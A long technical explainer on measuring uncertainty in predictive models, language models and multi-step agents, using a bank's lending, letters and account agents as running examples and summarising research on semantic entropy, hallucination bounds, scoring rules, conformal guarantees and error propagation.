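Suppose a further check has an 80% chance of lowering the estimate to 3% and a 20% chance of raising it to 28%. At 3% the bank would lend, with an expected loss of $150. At 28% it would refuse, with an expected loss of $360. The weighted average is $192, so the check reduces the uncertainty by $208 and is worth buying at any price below that. A check that could only move the estimate to 7% or 9% would be worth nothing, because the bank would lend in either case. It would still reduce the entropy, so entropy alone is not a reliable measure of the value of information.

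On this account, the reducible part of an uncertainty is how much it should fall once particular new data arrive. That amount depends on how those data are generated and how the system learns from them. Bickford Smith and colleagues show that the usual mutual information is only an estimate of the long-run fall in uncertainty, and can be a very poor one. They still consider it useful for choosing data, because it roughly tracks how much the next observation would reveal about the model's weights.

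*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) extends the idea and derives many of the competing measures from the choice of model and loss. It also adds a term for the gap between the model and reality. In the lending example, the $400 is only as reliable as the 8% it is based on, and a badly miscalibrated model would produce an equally precise figure.

### The case for keeping the division

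Alamri and colleagues also cite the most direct defence, *The Aleatoric-Epistemic Dichotomy of Uncertainty is Meaningful and Indispensable for Machine Learning* (2026), in which Yusuf Sale and others argue that the division's alleged failures "are better understood as flaws of particular mathematical frameworks".

This fits much of the evidence. The two-hypothesis example sets one measure against another, Mucsányi and colleagues themselves attribute their correlations to the formulas, and Young's theorem applies only if "more data" means more data of the same kind. None of this removes the difference between a die known to be fair and one that may be loaded. The straight-line and chatbot examples are harder to dismiss, because in them the boundary between the two types of uncertainty depends on what the analyst is willing to change. Defenders of the division accept some of this. Sale, Bülte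 and colleagues (2026) say in *What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?* that how a source of uncertainty is classified depends on the task and the modelling assumptions.

Kirchhof and colleagues also want to keep the terms. They agree that the words quickly convey what a method is meant to do, and that the distinction still matters in training, particularly in choosing which examples to label. They ask only that researchers define the terms each time and say what the estimate is for.

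### What a risk assessor can keep

An assessor can work out which action would reduce a given uncertainty, and by how much, without settling this dispute or deciding what is aleatoric, as in these examples from lending.

| Why the bank is uncertain | What would reduce the uncertainty |
|---|---|
| It has few records of similar borrowers | More records of the same kind |
| It has never lent to applicants like this one | Trial loans to some of them |
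| Its model fits a straight line to a curve | A more flexible model |
| The application form omits something relevant | Another question on the form |
| The borrower may fall ill next year | Nothing available today, so the bank can only limit the loan or charge for the risk |

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) acknowledges that the source of the uncertainty may not matter if a decision can't wait. That holds for a single decision, but it can fail badly for many decisions made with the same system because, as Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen explain, shared ignorance makes separate events dependent on each other.

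Suppose a bank installs software to process 1,000 payments, whose error rate is equally likely to be 1% or 19%. The software will make either about 10 errors or about 190. The chance of an error on any one payment is 10%, so if the bank treats the errors as independent, it will expect about 100, give or take 20. A reserve that covers 120 errors would then seem ample, but there is a 50% chance that it will be far too small.

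Relabelling an uncertainty can therefore change the result of a risk assessment. *Robustness of Decision Insights Under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications* (2013) examined this for nuclear plant safety margins and concluded that the lessons for decision-makers would probably depend on how analysts classified the uncertainties. An assessor who can't settle the classification can run the analysis both ways and see whether the decision changes.

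## What changes when the system generates text?

A letter to a customer has no single later outcome to check it against, as a loan does. Many different letters would be acceptable, somebody has to read each one to judge whether it is right, and the customer's question may be unclear. Engineers therefore have to adapt the methods for predictive models before using them on text, where some of the formulas give misleading results.

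### Why the usual split fails

In the bank's refund letter, the model gave "five" days a probability of 0.6, "ten" 0.3 and "two" 0.1, for an entropy of 1.30 bits. The formula that splits entropy into aleatoric and epistemic parts calculates the epistemic part from the disagreement between several models, but the bank runs one language model with one fixed set of weights. The formula therefore counts all 1.30 bits as aleatoric, even though the refund period is a fact that a clerk could look up.

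Running several models would bring the disagreement back, but it would take a lot of computation. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) rates most ensembles of language models as computationally demanding, even those that train only small add-ons to a shared base model.

Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, compare the model with an imaginary ideal one instead. If p* stands for the ideal model's probabilities and p for the real model's, then

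total uncertainty = entropy of p* + divergence of p from p*

The first part is aleatoric, because an ideal model lacks no knowledge, and the second is epistemic. If the true refund period is ten days and an ideal model would always write "ten", the aleatoric part is zero and the epistemic part is −log₂ 0.3, or 1.74 bits. This is the opposite of the classical result and much closer to common sense. However, nobody has an ideal model. Bakman and colleagues approximate it by the same model with the best possible prompt, but that is also unavailable, so they estimate the gap from the real model's internal states.

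Text adds two further complications. The first is that the same meaning can be worded in different ways. "Within ten days" and "ten days from today" split the probability between them, so a model can look uncertain when only its phrasing varies. The second is underspecification, when a request leaves out what the user wants or needs. For the customer who didn't say which card the fee was on, the answers may vary because more than one is correct. But a model that always assumes the newer card will give the same answer every time, and nothing in its output will reveal the assumption. Some of the methods that Ou and colleagues review measure uncertainty in the input by rephrasing or completing the question in several ways and checking whether the answer changes.

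### Four kinds of estimator

Most estimators for a single answer use one of four signals.

| Signal | Access needed | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probabilities as well as text | Almost nothing extra | Mixes doubt about facts with choice of words, and depends on length |
| Confidence stated in words | Text only | A few more tokens or one more request | Can be overconfident, and changes with the prompt |
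| Agreement among samples | Text only | Several more answers, plus comparisons | Misses errors that the model repeats |
| Probes of internal states | The network's activations | Labelled examples, then very little | Weaker on unfamiliar kinds of question |

Token probabilities require the least extra computation of any uncertainty signal, because the model computes them anyway, but not every provider reveals them. *Absurd World* (2026) used models from OpenAI and Google for its entropy analysis because both companies supply these figures, and found that wrong answers often had higher entropy than right ones. The probability of a whole answer is harder to interpret because it falls as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer has a probability of 35% and a 40-token answer 1.5%. Engineers often average the log-probabilities to remove this effect, which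 works fairly well in practice but has little theoretical basis.

Training can also distort the probabilities. Developers first train a model on large amounts of text (pretraining), then adjust it to be more helpful and accurate (post-training). In OpenAI's tests on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after post-training.

An evaluator can ask a model how sure it is without any special access to the model. In a variant called P(True), the evaluator shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true and reads the probability the model assigns to "true". Ou and colleagues warn that such self-assessments combine uncertainty about the answer with sensitivity to how the prompt is written. Lin and colleagues found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a simple baseline.

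A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a network's internal activations whether an answer is right. Training it requires answers that people have already marked, and it may learn patterns that hold only for those questions. Bakman and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by looking for three features: whether the model relies on the document it was given, whether it has understood the document, and whether it is answering honestly. After training on a small amount of labelled data, their method needs only three simple vector multiplications per answer. It outperformed earlier trained probes by up to 13 points on a measure of how well uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones, and it did better than a standard probe on unfamiliar question sets. The tests covered only questions about a supplied document, so they don't show how well the method would work without one.

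### Semantic entropy

Agreement among samples is the most studied signal. Its best-known measure is semantic entropy, which measures how much the samples differ in meaning rather than wording. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) calculates it as follows:

1. They put the same question to the model ten times, with sampling switched on.
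2. They group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which another language model can judge. A new answer has to be compared with only one member of each existing group.
3. They estimate each group's probability by adding up the probabilities of its answers and rescaling so that the groups total one. Where the provider hides the probabilities, they use each group's share of the ten answers.
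4. They compute the entropy over the groups.

For example, a customer asks what a replacement card costs, and the model produces ten answers, all worded differently. Seven mean that it is free, two that it costs $5 and one that it costs $10. The semantic entropy is

−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 1.16 bits

Counting each wording as a separate answer would give log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, the same as if the model had named ten different prices. The bank could hold back any letter whose semantic entropy exceeds a threshold, but it would need examples marked correct or incorrect to choose it, because 1.16 bits is not a probability of error.

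The grouping step requires judgement. One test question asked when a television company launched its digital service. The method put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate groups, which made the model look uncertain about a fact it had right. The exact day hardly mattered for that question, but it would matter to a customer asking when a payment is due.

A letter usually makes several claims, and the samples may differ only in which claims they include. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split longer texts into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured the semantic entropy of new answers to those questions. On 150 claims from biographies that GPT-4 had written of 21 people, this method identified false claims substantially better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

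In its main experiment, "Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" tested models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, meaning that a randomly chosen wrong answer received a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time. P(True) scored 0.70, while entropy over wordings and a trained probe each scored 0.69. These results show that grouping answers by meaning helps, but the figures can't be carried over to a current model that looks things up. The tested models are several generations old, and the experiment withheld the passages that accompany some of the questions because the models made too few errors with them to study.

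### How answer length distorts the tests

Such comparisons of uncertainty estimators require marking the answers right or wrong, and the marking can favour one estimator over another. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) showed in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that answer length often affects both the uncertainty score and the mark.

ROUGE-L, a common automatic metric, scores an answer by its word overlap with a reference answer. If the reference is "ten days" and the model writes "We will refund the fee within ten days", all of the reference appears in the answer, but only two of the answer's eight words appear in the reference. The usual way of combining these proportions gives a score of 0.4, and researchers often count anything below 0.5 as wrong. The longer answer also tends to have a lower total probability than "ten days" alone, so an estimator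 based on that probability rates it as uncertain and is counted as having detected an error, even though the answer is correct.

Random marking errors would only push every estimator's AUROC towards 0.5, but Santilli and colleagues proved that errors correlated with the uncertainty score can change which estimator looks best. They tested eight estimators with seven marking methods, on four models and four sets of questions. When answers were marked by word overlap or text similarity, using an answer's length as its uncertainty score was competitive with purpose-built methods. When language models marked the answers, length came last. Language models also agreed best with human annotators on a sample of 450 answers, although Santilli and colleagues advise checking them against people before each new use. If the same model marks the answers and supplies the uncertainty score, its errors may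 again favour one method.

More recent comparisons still favour methods that measure agreement among samples, but not always semantic entropy. Ou and colleagues tested 21 methods on five models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families, using trivia, school mathematics and programming tasks. The two best methods overall score how similar the sampled answers are to one another, without first grouping them by meaning. Rankings changed with the type of task and with whether the model reasoned before answering, so a bank would have to test any method on its own letters. Larger models also produced lower uncertainty estimates, but a bank can't tell from the estimates alone whether those models make correspondingly fewer errors.

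*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) found a sharp contrast between token probabilities and agreement among samples in very small models. On one multiple-choice question, a model with half a billion parameters gave the wrong answer, D, with a token entropy of zero. Five samples then produced D, A, B, D and C, a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits. That was high enough to send the question to a larger model, which answered it correctly. If D had a probability near one, five samples would be unlikely to differ so much, so the two measurements probably come from different sampling settings. An uncertainty estimate can therefore depend heavily on the temperature and the prompt, as well as on the model.

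### Errors that every sample repeats

Semantic entropy depends only on how the model spreads its probability over meanings, not on which meaning is true. Suppose the bank has raised the price of a replacement card, but the model learned from old brochures and gives a 98% probability to "free". The chance that all ten sampled answers are "free" is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, and in that case the measured entropy is zero. Taking more samples would only estimate the 98% more precisely.

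Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to find "confabulations", wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They state that it doesn't cover misconceptions learned from the training data or systematic errors of reasoning. Such errors are not rare. *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026), which looks for signs of instability while a model reasons, reports that a non-trivial share of errors are "stable wrong".

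To find these errors, the bank needs information from outside the model, such as its current price list. A program that checks every price in a letter against the list will catch the outdated "free" no matter how often the model repeats it.

### Why a calibrated model must invent some facts

A fluent but false statement from a language model is usually called a hallucination. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a well-calibrated model will invent certain kinds of facts at a predictable rate, even if it was trained only on true statements.

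The argument uses an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing: the chance that the next item in a series will be new is roughly the share of past items that appeared exactly once. If a model is trained on 1,000 notices that each give one person's birthday, and 200 of them concern people who appear only once, about 20% of future notices will concern people who are not in the training data.

Calibration here means that the model's probabilities for statements match, on average, how often such statements occur in real text. Since about 20% of real notices give a new birthday, about 20% of the model's notices should too. But nothing in the training data indicates which new birthdays are correct, and each person has 364 wrong dates for every right one. Almost all of that 20% will therefore be false. With a probability of at least 99%, given some assumptions about how facts are distributed,

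hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents.

This version is too weak for the birthday example, because the third term is 300 ÷ 364, or 0.82, which takes the bound below zero. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) reduced that term to 2 ÷ 364 in a model that also allows for questions and for answers such as "I don't know". With 100 million training examples, perfect calibration and 20% of facts seen once, the new formula gives a hallucination rate of at least 18%. They also proved that a calibrated model can get close to this limit, so the bound can't be raised much. In simulations by Miao and Kearns, described in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), more novelty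 in the training set also led to more hallucination.

The theorem applies to arbitrary facts that rarely appear in the training data, such as the birthdays of private individuals. It doesn't imply errors about capital cities, which appear many times, or about arithmetic, which follows rules. It also largely excludes invented book and article titles, a notorious kind of hallucination, because most publications are mentioned repeatedly. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may explain these inventions.

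The theorem also doesn't say that a finished product must hallucinate. Post-training can reduce hallucination by giving up some calibration, and OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that a model can decline to answer. However, Das and Srivastava (2026) proved in *Innovation* that, under similar assumptions, any model that produces statements absent from its training data will very probably hallucinate, calibrated or not, and that more data alone won't prevent it. One of their assumptions is that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for strangers' birthdays, but not for sums or logical conclusions, which a model can work out correctly without having seen them before.

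The bank should expect made-up details wherever a letter needs a fact that appeared once or never in the training data. A customer's refund date is such a fact, so the model should get it from the account record.

### Scoring rules that reward guessing

Models can decline to answer, but they still often guess. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the tests that developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Of ten influential tests they examined, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal.

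A penalty for errors changes the best strategy. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and declining earns zero, a model with a probability p of being right should answer only if

p − (1 − p)L > 0, or p > L/(1 + L)

With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the penalty in the question, since the right amount of caution depends on the stakes. A bank might accept a lower threshold for questions about branch opening hours than for questions about mortgage terms.

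Researchers tested this idea on 4,326 factual questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. As a simple safeguard, each model answered twice and declined to answer if the two answers were inconsistent. When the question mentioned no penalty for wrong answers, the safeguard cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to 14% and its right answers from 49% to 42%. A leaderboard based on accuracy would therefore rank the safer version lower. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty tested, including zero, where the models compared their two answers and chose the better one.

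The same experiment showed that the models were overconfident. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question. A stated rule made them somewhat more cautious, but still less cautious than they should have been.

### Conformal methods for text

Conformal prediction can turn any of these uncertainty scores into a rule with a guarantee, but the guarantee may not be the one a user expects. In one of Dobriban's examples, the system declines to answer when its score is too high. The bank could generate replies to 99 past letters, compute the semantic entropy of each and use the 90th smallest as its threshold. If future letters are exchangeable with those 99, the system will decline at most 10% of them on average. This guarantee covers only how often customers get no answer, so many of the remaining replies could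 still be wrong.

A guarantee of correctness requires people to check the letters used for calibration. One approach deletes doubtful claims from each letter a bank writes. Reviewers mark every claim in 99 past letters as true or false, and the system gives each claim a confidence. Each letter's score is the highest confidence of any false claim in it, or zero if it has none. The bank uses the 90th smallest score as a threshold and keeps only the claims in new letters whose confidence is above it. A new letter then has at least a 90% probability of containing no false claims.

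The method can meet this target by deleting nearly everything, because a letter with no claims has no false claims. If the model often makes false claims with high confidence, the threshold will be high and the edited letters will be short. The guarantee also does not cover omissions, so a letter may pass even if the method has deleted the one sentence the customer needed.

Other conformal methods return a set of possible answers, which should include at least one acceptable answer at the chosen rate. Nobody can list every possible letter, so one solution in Dobriban's review adds an "everything else" option to the set. This keeps the guarantee valid, but the option gives the customer little to act on.

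All these guarantees are averages over the letters the bank expects to receive, and "correct" means whatever the reviewers accepted. If the reviewers overlooked a kind of error during calibration, the 90% doesn't cover it. Dobriban wrote in 2025 that such statistical methods were still mainly a research topic and rarely part of mainstream products.

### Different answers to identical requests

Identical requests can produce different answers even at temperature zero, a setting that should remove all randomness. tianpan.co's *temperature zero is not determinism* (2026) describes a test in which the AI company Thinking Machines sent the same request to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. The replies first diverged at around the 103rd token.

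The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the problem mainly to batching. A server processes requests from many users together, and the size of the batch affects how it divides up and orders the additions. Engineers often assume instead that the order varies because a chip's parallel calculations finish at unpredictable times. The rounding errors are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model picks, which affects the rest of the text.

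A customer's letter can therefore get a different reply because the server was busier. Engineers can prevent this by making the software add numbers in the same order for every batch size, though this makes it slower. Variation from rounding can't replace proper sampling when measuring semantic entropy, because it appears only where tokens are nearly tied and doesn't follow the model's probabilities. If a customer complains about a wrong promise, the bank may not be able to reproduce the letter by rerunning the request, so it needs to keep a copy of every letter it sends.

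## What changes when the system acts over many steps?

An employee can read a letter before it goes out, but an agent that has removed a late fee and moved a payment date has usually made several unchecked tool calls along the way, with later calls depending on the results of earlier ones. People need to know how likely the whole task is to succeed, and the obvious ways of estimating this from the agent's confidence at each step can be badly wrong.

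### A formal model of an agent

Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, describe an agent's run using three quantities:

- An action, A, is anything the agent does, such as asking the customer a question, calling the account software or reasoning about what to do next.
- An observation, O, is what comes back, such as the customer's reply or an account balance.
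- The environment state, E, is the record of the conversation so far plus the bank's database. The agent can read the whole record but sees the database only through its tools.

At each turn i, the agent draws an action from a probability distribution that depends on the previous state and observation. A fixed rule, h, updates the state, and the customer or the software then returns a new observation:

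Aᵢ ~ P(A | Eᵢ₋₁, Oᵢ₋₁)

Eᵢ = h(Eᵢ₋₁, Oᵢ₋₁, Aᵢ)

Oᵢ ~ P(O | Aᵢ, Eᵢ)

The probability of the whole run is the product of the probabilities of its parts, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If U stands for entropy, then

U(run) = U(E₀, O₀) + Σᵢ [U(Aᵢ | Eᵢ₋₁, Oᵢ₋₁) + U(Oᵢ | Aᵢ, Eᵢ)]

The first term covers the task and the customer's opening request. The rest covers the agent's choices and the observations it receives. If the agent takes one action and receives no further observations, this reduces to the case of a single letter.

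The sum measures how unpredictable the run is, not how likely it is to fail. Suppose the customer has two cards and is equally likely to mean either. If the agent asks which card the customer means, the total rises by 1 bit because the reply could be either card. If it always assumes the customer means the newer card, it adds nothing to the total but is wrong half the time. The total also rises if the agent might look up either the fee or the payment date first, even though the order doesn't affect the result.

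Oh and colleagues want successful runs to have lower total uncertainty, on average, than failed ones. They therefore sketch a version in which a well-founded question or lookup lowers the total by the amount of information it provides about the request. The proposal is untested, and it needs a classifier to recognise such actions and an estimate of mutual information, which is hard to obtain for text.

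### Five sources of uncertainty

Lin and colleagues list five sources of uncertainty in agents. The table gives an example of each for the bank's agent.

| Source | Example | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | The customer has two cards and asks to move "the payment" | Ask which card |
| Epistemic | The model doesn't know the bank's current rule on waiving fees | Look up the rule, or pass the case to an employee |
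| Tools and environment | The account software returns yesterday's balance | Query it again, or check another record |
| Accumulation | The agent misreads the card number early on and uses it in every later step | Go back to the misreading and plan again |
| Other agents | A second agent approves the change because it trusts the first one's summary | Check the summary against the account record |

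These categories overlap because the last three describe where uncertainty enters and how it spreads rather than what kind it is. For example, an outdated balance could count as aleatoric, because it looks like random noise when the agent reads it, or as epistemic, because a second query may correct it.

Methods that examine only the model can't detect errors in what its tools return. For example, five models that all receive yesterday's balance instead of today's may agree perfectly on the wrong figure. Estimating the uncertainty of other people's messages is also difficult. Oh and colleagues ran customer service tasks in which a second language model played the customer, and used the agent's model to estimate how predictable the customer's messages were. These estimates differed markedly from the probabilities the customer model had assigned to its own messages. A separate model instructed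 to predict the next message often came closer.

### Why confidence in each step does not give confidence in the whole

If each step has a 99% chance of success, a common calculation gives a ten-step task a 90% chance of success, a 50-step task 61% and a 100-step task 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰). To complete 100 steps with 99% reliability, an agent would need to succeed at each step about 99.99% of the time.

This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, so success at one step doesn't change the probability of success at the next. It also assumes the agent can't recover from errors, so one failed step makes the whole task fail. Neither assumption generally holds for agents, and the first can fail even when the confidence at every step is perfectly calibrated.

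Lin and colleagues prove this with a two-step agent whose success depends on a coin toss. In the example of the customer with two cards, the uncertainty about which card the customer means plays the same role as the coin. The agent has to remove a fee and then move a payment date, both on that card. It has no idea which card is meant, so it gives each step a 50% chance of success. This estimate is calibrated, because each step succeeds half the time. Multiplying the two gives a 25% chance that the whole task succeeds.

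If the agent picks one card and uses it for both steps, the steps are either both right or both wrong, so the true chance of success is 50%. If it uses one card for the fee and the other for the date, exactly one step is right and the task always fails. The agent's confidence at each step is the same in both cases, so you can't tell from it whether the agent succeeds half the time or never.

The gap comes from the correlation between the steps. If p₁ and p₂ are their success rates and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes, then

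P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The last term is the covariance. If each step succeeds half the time, the formula becomes ¼ + ρ/4, so the chance that both succeed is 50% when ρ = 1 and zero when ρ = −1. If each step succeeds 90% of the time and the correlation is 0.5, the chance that both succeed is 85.5%, compared with 81% if the steps were independent.

One way to avoid the problem is to count a step as successful only if the task can still be completed afterwards. By this definition, the first step never succeeds when the agent uses a different card for each step, because even the right choice leads to a wrong one. The 50% confidence in that step is then no longer calibrated, so the contradiction disappears. But nobody can observe this kind of success while the agent is running, because it depends on what can still happen later.

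Multiplication does give the right answer if each factor is the chance that a step succeeds given that all the earlier steps did. Measuring those chances takes a lot of data. If 5% of the remaining error-free runs go wrong at each step, only about 77 of 1,000 runs get through 50 steps without an error, so the estimates for late steps depend on few runs.

Overconfidence at each step can matter more than correlation between errors. Suppose an agent states 95% confidence at each of 20 independent steps but is right 90% of the time. Its stated confidence implies a 36% chance of getting every step right, but the true chance is 12%. Lin and colleagues tested this by giving a model chains of four unrelated questions. Calibration error was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for whole chains. In the one condition where errors were measurably correlated, overconfidence shifted the estimate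 by 0.47 and correlation shifted it by about 0.05.

Correlation was stronger in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as finding and moving an object. Lin and colleagues gave agents up to 50 steps and counted a step as wrong if it lengthened the remaining route to the goal. For the model Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the steps gave a 49% chance of no wrong step in the first 20, but the true rate was 62%. Over 50 steps, the figures were 14% and 27%.

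In the same runs, the two models tested got back to where they had been before the first wrong step in about 60% of cases, but completed the task in only 10% and 8%. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps used up in undoing the damage. Harder tasks may also cause both more errors and more failures, so the error itself may explain only part of the low completion rate. A bank agent with no tight limit on steps might recover more often, but it can't undo a transfer to a stranger as easily as a change of payment date.

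Conformal guarantees also weaken over many steps. Suppose the set of possible actions at each step omits the right one at most 1% of the time. If a bank does not know how the omissions are related, it can conclude only that the chance of at least one omission over 50 steps is no more than 50 × 1%, or 50%.

### Do existing estimates predict failure?

Oh and colleagues tested three uncertainty estimates on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks. An agent helps a customer with orders and returns in the retail tasks, and with a faulty phone connection in the telecom tasks. GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 each attempted 114 tasks of each type once, with Kimi-K2.5 playing the customer. The researchers averaged each estimate over each run and used AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, to measure how well it separated failures from successes.

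| Agent and tasks | Tasks completed | Token probability | Token entropy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 51% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 52% | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 45% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 96% | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Most of these results are close to chance. Kimi-K2.5 failed only about four telecom tasks, so its figures in the last row mean very little. Averaging uncertainty over a run can also hide important changes during the run. In telecom, uncertainty fell more steeply towards the end of failed runs than of successful ones.

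The experiment left out semantic entropy and other measures of agreement among samples, which Oh and colleagues consider too computationally demanding for long runs. Ten samples at each of 50 steps would require 500 generations. Repeating whole runs can be impossible outside a simulation because sending a message or deleting a file changes the environment, as Lin and colleagues note.

GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and newer models have replaced both agents, but the problem is not confined to these two. *From Sequence to Structure* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B on the benchmark's airline tasks. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.485. Its output probability scored 0.205, which means it tended to assign higher probabilities to its text in runs that failed. In the paper's main comparison, output probability scored 0.547 for the same model on the same benchmark, so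 such figures depend heavily on which tasks are used or how the score is calculated.

Lin and colleagues asked agents at every step how likely they were to complete the task. Two models took at most six steps to answer each of 300 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents. Two others played ALFWorld, with 512 runs for Qwen3.5-9B and 416 for Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the average stated chance of success minus the actual success rate, in percentage points, so positive numbers mean overconfidence.

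| Model and task | Success rate | Early steps | Late steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 66% | −9.6 | +28.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 72% | +24.5 | +60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51% | −11.7 | +42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 32% | +30.1 | +83.2 |

All four models were much too confident late in a run, when a warning may be most needed. Pooling the steps can hide this. For Qwen2.5-32B, early underconfidence partly offset late overconfidence, giving a pooled calibration error of 0.125. A correction fitted to all the steps together lowered the pooled error to 0.028 but hardly changed the late overconfidence, so a bank that checked only the pooled error would think it had fixed the problem.

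In ALFWorld, a forecast based only on the number of steps taken so far separated successes from failures far better than the agent's stated confidence did. The step count had an AUROC of 0.755 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.768 for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.533 and 0.293 for stated confidence. Successful runs tend to finish early, so an agent still working at step 45 has probably failed. Yet Llama's stated confidence rose from roughly 60% early in a run to more than 80% near the step limit.

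The step count was less useful on HotpotQA, where most runs took about three steps. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it ranked runs no better than chance, and the model's stated confidence ranked them better. For Qwen2.5-32B, the difference between the two measures was too small to tell which was better. A bank can't assume that an agent's confidence adds anything to a step count, but it can easily compare the two on its own tasks.

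In ALFWorld, the models were underconfident about single steps throughout the run, even while they were overconfident about the task, so calibrating one kind of confidence would not calibrate the other. The evidence from long runs comes only from two small models (eight and nine billion parameters). Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable of the four, took an average of 2.7 steps, and its figure for late in the run comes from only 13 observations. These results are therefore weak evidence of how well today's strongest agents judge their progress over long tasks.

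### Tracing uncertainty through a run

An average treats every step alike, although an early misreading matters only if later steps rely on it. The method that Ma and colleagues propose, RUPA, turns the record of a run into a graph. Each instruction, action and tool result is a node, and links connect it to the earlier ones it depends on or repeats. The risk at step t is

Rₜ = λᵤUₜ + λₕHₜ

where Uₜ is the uncertainty of the step itself and Hₜ is the uncertainty inherited from earlier steps. The two λs are weights. For the model's own steps, Uₜ comes from token entropy, and for tools it comes from signs of trouble such as failed calls and empty results. Inherited uncertainty fades with distance unless later steps keep renewing it.

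If the bank's agent misreads a card number, a later low-entropy step that uses the number can still get a high risk score, but only if the model showed uncertainty when it read the number or a tool later returned an error. If the model was confident in the wrong number and that number belongs to a real card, there may be no uncertainty to pass on.

Ma and colleagues tested RUPA with six open models on τ²-bench, command-line tasks and general research questions. Compared with the strongest earlier method, RUPA raised the average AUROC from 0.694 to 0.718 for MiniMax-M2.7 and from 0.608 to 0.656 for Qwen3.5-27B. It also detected failures earlier in a run. The gains are consistent but small. A bank using a score of this quality would still miss many failures or stop many runs that would have succeeded.

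A different approach allows for recovery. Tran-Truong and Le, whose work Lin and colleagues review, treat a run as movement between a few states, with fixed probabilities at each step. Suppose an agent that is on track has a 10% chance of finishing at each step and a 5% chance of going off track. Once off track, it has a 30% chance of getting back and a 10% chance of failing for good. Otherwise it stays where it is. If r is the chance of eventual success from on track and s the chance from off track, then

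r = 0.10 + 0.85r + 0.05s

s = 0.30r + 0.60s

The solution is r = 89% and s = 67%. If going off track always meant failure, r would be 67%, so in this example recovery prevents two thirds of failures. The result depends on the choice of states, and this simple version ignores time limits, which seem to have mattered a great deal in ALFWorld.

### Errors passed between agents

A bank may divide the work among several agents, with one reading the customer's message, another applying the fee rules and a third operating the account software. *Mitigating Uncertainty Interactions in GenAI-based Adaptive Systems* (Vaidhyanathan, Villegas and colleagues, 2026), a position paper without measurements, describes how one agent can store an invented fact in shared memory and another can retrieve it and use it in a tool call. At the bank, the first agent might wrongly record that the customer has only one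 card. The agent that changes the date would then have no reason to ask which card the customer meant, and no check of that agent alone would reveal the error.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, calculate how errors pass between agents. Let u be the chance that an agent makes a new error, r₁, r₂ and so on the chances that the messages it receives are wrong, and α₁, α₂ and so on the chances that it accepts a message that is wrong. The chance that its output is wrong is

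r = 1 − (1 − u)(1 − α₁r₁)(1 − α₂r₂)…

Suppose the message reader is wrong 20% of the time and a second agent relies on its output. If the second agent accepts 90% of the reader's errors and makes new errors 5% of the time, it will be wrong about 22% of the time. If it accepts only 20% of the reader's errors, its error rate falls to about 9%, which is lower than the reader's.

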